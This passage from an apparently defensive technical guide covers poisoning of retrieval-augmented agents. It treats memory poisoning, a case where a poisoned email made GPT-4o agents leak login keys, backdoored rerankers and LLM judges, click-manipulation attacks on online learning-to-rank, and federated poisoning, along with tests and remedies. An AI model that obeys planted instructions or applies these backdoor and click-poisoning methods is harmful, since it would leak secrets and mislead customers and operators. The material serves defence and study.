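2. Search the memory for the instruction, including reworded and partial versions.
3. Run 20 further tasks, some similar and some unrelated, and record whether the agent retrieves the instruction and whether it obeys.
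4. Delete the original record and run the tasks again, to see whether copies remain.
5. Repeat the test with an empty memory and with one full of real cases.

The tester should repeat the whole test many times, because an agent may ignore the instruction in one run and obey it in the next. If it never obeys in 20 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If it never obeys in 100 runs, that limit falls to 3%.

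If the memory fails the test, the simplest remedy is to store less. The company could save the customer's request, the action and its result, but no text from web pages or emails. Every record should list the sources the agent read and the older records it retrieved. Staff who find a poisoned record can then trace and delete its copies.

### Limiting what retrieved text can cause

Some poisoned text will probably get past these tests, so the damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, a user asked a group of agents running on GPT-4o only to summarize emails, and a single poisoned email made them send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models also followed many of the instructions in MemoryDojo.

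The company can enforce permissions in ordinary program code, where no retrieved text can change them:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search and read | Allowed, up to a fixed number of searches |
| Book an engineer | Only at the address in the customer's account |
| Issue a refund | Only to the original payment card, with staff approval above €50 |
| Send an email | Only to the customer's registered address |
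| Delete a record | Never by the agent |

With the last rule, the health-records agent could have retrieved every planted record without deleting anything. Under the rules for bookings, refunds and emails, the address or card comes from the company's database, so a planted passage may cause the agent to issue a refund but can't change who receives the money.

Staff approval works only if people read what they approve. An employee who sees 300 requests a day will soon stop reading them, so the company should require approval only for large or irreversible actions. The approval screen should show which passages and past cases the agent used, since an odd source may be the only visible sign of an attack.

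Permissions don't protect customers from bad advice, which the agent can give without using any tool. For dangerous situations, such as a smell of gas, the company should skip retrieval and show a fixed page written by its own staff.

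## Protecting rerankers and rankers that learn from clicks

Suppose the heating company adds a reranker to pick the best five of the retriever's top 50 passages. It also wants the ranker behind its website's search page to learn from what customers click. An attacker who can influence either model may be able to change the order of the passages even if the retriever and the corpus are sound.

### How much a reranker helps

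Because a reranker reads the question and the passage together, it tends to give a low score to a passage that doesn't answer the question. It would probably have placed the copies of invoices above the planted page on returns.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well older poisoning attacks survive this step. These attacks target fixed questions and have no trigger. The table gives the share of target questions from Natural Questions for which GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer.

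| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| CRCP, built to survive both steps | 92.81% | 92.19% |

The drop can't be attributed to the reranker alone, because the researchers also added chunking, which cuts documents into short pieces before indexing. With 128-character pieces, the best-matching piece of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question, so many pieces may never have reached the reranker. The best-matching piece of a CRCP document kept 81%.

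CRCP, the researchers' own attack, optimises the planted text against both a retriever and a reranker, and makes each piece coherent enough to stand alone. Its success rate fell to 55.8% without the reranker optimisation and to 43.4% without the coherence step, so coherence mattered at least as much. The attacker doesn't need the victim's own reranker and can optimise the text against a similar public one.

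A reranker therefore hinders careless attacks but offers only weak protection against an attacker who expects it. It also can't recover useful passages that a backdoored retriever has kept out of the top 50.

Language models can also act as rerankers by scoring one passage at a time, comparing two passages, or ordering a whole list (*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, 2025). Crafted text can mislead such models without any backdoor. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), adding the query or its keywords to a passage had little effect on two language models that judged relevance, but adding sentences misled them easily. Anyone who can edit the corpus can try this, so the company still needs its checks on the wiki.

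### A backdoor in the reranker itself

There is little evidence on backdoored rerankers. The clearest test is a short case study in *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about language models that grade other models' answers. The researchers added one rare token to 10% of a set of 200,000 MS MARCO passages, trained a BERT reranker on the full set, and tested it on 6,980 queries.

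| Planted passage in the | Poisoned | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 96.9% | 0.687% |
| Top 5 | 98.0% | 3.13% |
| Top 10 | 98.5% | 6.81% |

The clean rates rise almost in proportion to the length of the list, as if the passage landed at a random place among about 150. With the backdoor, the same kind of passage almost always came first. Mean reciprocal rank was 0.205 in the poisoned setting and 0.226 in the clean one. These figures probably measure how the correct passages ranked, since a passage that nearly always came first would score close to 1. If so, ordinary accuracy fell by about 9%, which an operator could easily miss without a clean model for comparison.

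The trigger in this attack is only in the passage, so the reranker promotes the passage for every query, whereas the grammar-mistake attack on retrievers needs mistakes in both the query and the passage. Because a reranker reads the two together, an attacker might be able to train it to promote passages containing the token only when the query also names a certain boiler. Tong and colleagues didn't try this.

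The planted passage still has to reach the reranker. The grammar-mistake attack on Natural Questions got a planted passage into the top 5 for 19% of the triggered questions and into the top 50 for 46%. If a backdoored reranker received the top 50 and moved planted passages to first place 97% of the time, a planted passage would come first for about 45% of those questions. A backdoored reranker could thus make a weak attack on the corpus or the retriever much more effective.

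The paper's main experiments, on models that score answers from 1 to 5, suggest how much access an attacker needs. This task is close to scoring passages one at a time. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data with a rare token and wanted the top score for 80 bad answers. An attacker who could choose only the texts succeeded with one answer, or about 1%. Choosing the labels as well raised the rate to 25%, and also choosing which examples to poison raised it to 93.8%. A labelling contractor is therefore a greater danger than the author of a web page that happens to end up in the training data.

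Two repairs worked on these grading models. Further training on clean data cut the rate of top scores from 93.8% to 6.25%. Averaging the weights of two grading models built on the same base model cut it to zero, even though both were poisoned. The researchers didn't report testing either repair on the reranker, and clean training failed on the retrievers that Xu and colleagues backdoored. A company should therefore still replace a suspect reranker if it can.

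Recommenders have the same weakness. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) describes an attacker who creates fake users and puts a trigger in the titles of the items those users choose. A recommender trained on this data learns to favour items with the trigger.

The heating company's engineer can adapt her earlier probe by inserting candidate triggers into passages:

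1. Take 50 questions and the 50 passages that the retriever returns for each.
2. Insert a candidate token into a passage that ranks near the bottom, and score it again.
3. Count how often the passage jumps to the top five, and compare the count with that of a reranker from an unrelated publisher.
4. Repeat the test with product names in the questions, in case the backdoor needs both.

If the reranker scores passages one at a time, only the altered passage needs a new score. At 500 scores a second, trying every token in the BERT vocabulary on all 50 questions takes about 51 minutes. A language model that orders whole lists has to reread the list after each change, so she could test only a few likely triggers.

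### How a ranker learns from clicks

Online learning to rank improves a ranking while people use it. In each round, the system shows a user a list, observes the clicks and updates its estimate of how attractive each item is. It needs no labelled data and adapts when users' interests change.

Clicks are hard to interpret because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Rankers therefore rely on a click model, a set of assumptions about how users read a list. Two simple ones are common:

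- **Position-based model.** The user looks at position k with probability χₖ. If they look, they click the item there with a probability equal to its attractiveness α. The chance of a click is χₖ × α.
- **Cascade model.** The user reads from the top, clicks the first item that appeals to them and stops. The chance of a click at position k is α for that item, multiplied by 1 − α for every item above it.

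Suppose a customer of the heating company searches for help with a noisy boiler and sees four pages. The company assumes that customers look at the four positions with probabilities of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Position and page | Attractiveness | Chance of a click, position-based | Chance of a click, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bleeding a radiator | 0.5 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2. Removing limescale | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
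| 3. Booking an engineer | 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| 4. An outside firm's service plan | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The ranker estimates an item's attractiveness by dividing its clicks by the estimated number of times users looked at it. In 100 searches, the service plan gets about 2 clicks from an estimated 20 looks, which gives 2/20 = 0.10. One extra click raises this by 0.05, whereas an extra click on the top-ranked page, which had 100 looks, would add only 0.01. Correcting for position is fair to items at the bottom of the list, but it also gives a false click there five times the effect of one at the top.

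### Keeping a poor item at the top

Two papers study how an attacker can exploit this. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to get a poor item into the list in nearly every round. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) try to get a poor item into first place.

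Over T rounds, both attacks succeed in T − o(T) of them, and the attacker alters o(T) clicks. Here o(T) stands for any quantity whose share of T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Many of the rankers in these papers add a bonus to each item's estimated attractiveness, so that they keep trying items they know little about. The bonus shrinks each time users see the item and grows slowly while they don't. The attacker of Zuo and colleagues deletes enough clicks on a rival item to hold its estimate a fixed margin Δ below a cautious estimate for the target. The ranker then tries the rival again only when the bonus exceeds the margin. After n trials, the bonus is roughly √(log T / n), so it equals Δ when

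n ≈ log T / Δ²

leaving out a constant factor. The ranker therefore tries each rival only about log T times, and the attacker rarely has to act.

The attacker has to be more careful under the cascade model, because the user clicks at most once. If the attacker deletes a click on the first page in the example, the ranker will treat all four pages as seen and rejected, including the target. The attacker therefore moves the click to the target, the service plan, so that the ranker treats the first three pages as rejected and the service plan as the one the customer wanted.

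A second method, which Wang and colleagues call attack-then-quit, suits rankers that settle the order early. BatchRank, for example, shows every item a set number of times, then separates the better items from the worse ones and never mixes the groups again. The attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears and no clicks on anything else. After 16 × L × log T rounds, where L is the number of items, the attacker can stop for good. For 50 items, the formula gives:

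| Total rounds | Rounds under attack | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9,210 | 9.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 11,052 | 1.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 12,894 | 0.13% |

With a hundred times as many rounds, the attack lasts only 40% longer. Although this growth is sublinear, the attack can still be large: with lists of five items, the attacker may have to alter up to five clicks in each attack round, and they control all the feedback the ranker receives in those rounds.

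Zuo and colleagues ran simulations of 100,000 rounds on random data and on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. Their attack altered 40% to 50% fewer clicks than a simpler attack that achieved about the same result. Wang and colleagues used lists of five items chosen from 50, and the attack-then-quit method kept the target item in first place almost throughout.

### What the attacker has to see and change

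In both papers, the attacker sees each list and each real click, and can change the click before the ranker receives it. Malicious staff or a compromised logging server could do that. Wang and colleagues suggest click farms, which pay people or run programs to click, as a practical way to do it. But a click farm can only add its own searches and clicks, not delete those of honest users.

In the four-page example, a program searches nine times after 100 genuine searches and clicks only the service plan. The service plan's estimate rises to 11/21.8 = 0.50 while the radiator page's falls to 50/109 = 0.46, so the service plan moves to first place. Genuine customers mostly ignore it there, and on average the radiator page is back on top after three more searches. To keep the service plan first, the attacker has to keep repeating the clicks, unless the ranker is one like BatchRank that never revises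 its earlier decisions.

The papers' guarantees therefore apply to a stronger attacker than most companies face. A click farm comes closest to that strength on rare searches, where it can supply most of the clicks.

Wang and colleagues also describe list poisoning, in which the attacker changes the list users see rather than their clicks. The attacker first uploads some very dull items. Whenever the ranker shows a good item, the attacker replaces it on the user's screen with a dull one. The user ignores the dull item, and the ranker lowers its estimate of how attractive the good item is. Malware in a browser extension could do this.

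The clicks in this attack are genuine, so they look normal. The method works against any ranker that would otherwise settle on the best list, but it can be slow. In the position-based simulations, it took about 500 rounds to succeed against TopRank and about 60,000 against BatchRank. It also affects only users who have the malware, but the analysis assumes that the attacker can change every list.

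### When several organisations train one ranker

Hospitals that can't share patient records can still train a ranker together through federated learning to rank. Each participant trains a copy on its own searches and clicks and sends only the new weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. The server never receives the clicks, so it can't check them.

Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, simulated ten participants, of whom one to four were attackers trying to make the shared ranker worse for everyone. They tried three attacks:

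- **Reversed clicks.** The attackers click irrelevant documents and ignore relevant ones. When the honest users' clicks were realistically noisy, two attackers out of ten did significant damage. When honest users clicked every relevant document and nothing else, it took more attackers.
- **Little Is Enough.** The attackers shift their weights slightly, by an amount that fits the normal variation between participants. This did less harm than reversed clicks in nearly every test.
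- **Fang's attack.** The attackers calculate weights that push the shared model in the wrong direction while getting past a particular defence. This was generally the most harmful. It worked best when the attackers could see the honest participants' weights, but with three or four attackers this advantage largely disappeared.

The defences replace the plain average with a rule that resists extreme values. Suppose eight honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one weight, and two attackers each send −5. The average is −0.2, so the attackers have reversed its sign. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values is 0.95.

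Two other rules compare whole sets of weights. Krum adopts the set closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several of the closest sets. These two did best against reversed clicks on the three larger datasets, while the median and the trimmed mean did better on the smallest. The defences rarely helped when there was only one attacker. The median and the trimmed mean worked better than Krum and Multi-Krum against Fang's attack.

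These rules also discard honest information. A children's hospital may send unusual weights because its patients are unusual, and Krum or the median would largely exclude those weights. When there was no attack, Krum and the median lowered search quality. The paper's summary lists Krum and the trimmed mean instead, so only Krum's effect is clear. The researchers also configured the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum with the true number of attackers, which a real operator wouldn't know.

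A group of known hospitals may do better to keep plain averaging and look for participants whose weights suddenly change. *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) adds a way to remove one participant's influence afterwards. The method uses the updates participants sent in earlier rounds, so it works only if somebody has stored them.

### When a click attack becomes conditional

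Most of these attacks are not backdoors. The click attacks promote an item for everyone, and the federated attacks make the whole ranker worse, so ordinary users can notice both.

A click attack becomes conditional when the ranker learns separately for each query or group of users. Suppose the company's customers make 10,000 searches a day, 40 of them for one heat pump. A program that adds 20 searches a day for that pump and always clicks the same page supplies a third of the data for that query but only 0.2% of all searches. The pump's name then becomes a natural trigger. A ranker that learns one set of weights for all queries is harder to manipulate this way, but the false clicks may affect its results for other searches.

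A separate ranking for customers in one town or with one type of account has the same weakness, and an attacker needs fewer false clicks when the group is smaller.

### Checks for a ranker that learns

Neither of the 2023 papers on click attacks tests a defence. The checks below are based on how the attacks work, but the success rates of these checks are unknown.

**Click rates by query.** For each query, the engineer should compare each page's clicks with what the click model predicts for its position. In the noisy-boiler example, the model predicts about 2 clicks on the service plan in 109 searches, and the log shows 11. A total for the whole website would hide this difference. She should also count the accounts behind the clicks, since nine clicks from one new account mean much less than nine from different customers. The log should record which page the customer clicked, not just its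 position. If malware has swapped the pages, such a log may show clicks on pages that the server never sent.

**Delayed updates.** If the company trains the ranker once a week instead of after every click, she has time to remove suspicious searches first. She can also count only one search per account for each query. The nine false searches would then count as one, and the service plan's estimate would reach only 3/20.2 = 0.15. The delay matters most for a new ranker or a new query, because an attack-then-quit attacker acts only at the start. Starting from a ranking that staff have reviewed would also help, since a few early clicks would then have less influence.

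The company can keep a frozen copy of the ranker that never learns from clicks and run it beside the live one. Each week the engineer lists the pages that the live ranker places first and the frozen one places near the bottom, and reads the few that moved most. Some of these moves will be real improvements. To tell which, she could show the frozen ranking to 5% of customers and compare how many in each group still phone for help. Phone calls are a useful check because a program that fakes clicks can't stop real customers from phoning.

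**Rollback.** She should save the ranker's state every week and keep the raw clicks. If she finds an attack, she can restore the last state saved before it began and retrain without the false clicks. Deleting the false clicks from the log is not enough for a ranker like BatchRank, which doesn't revisit earlier decisions. Genuine clicks from the attack period are also less reliable than usual, because customers were choosing from a list the attacker had rearranged. If they cover only a few weeks, it is safer to leave them out too.
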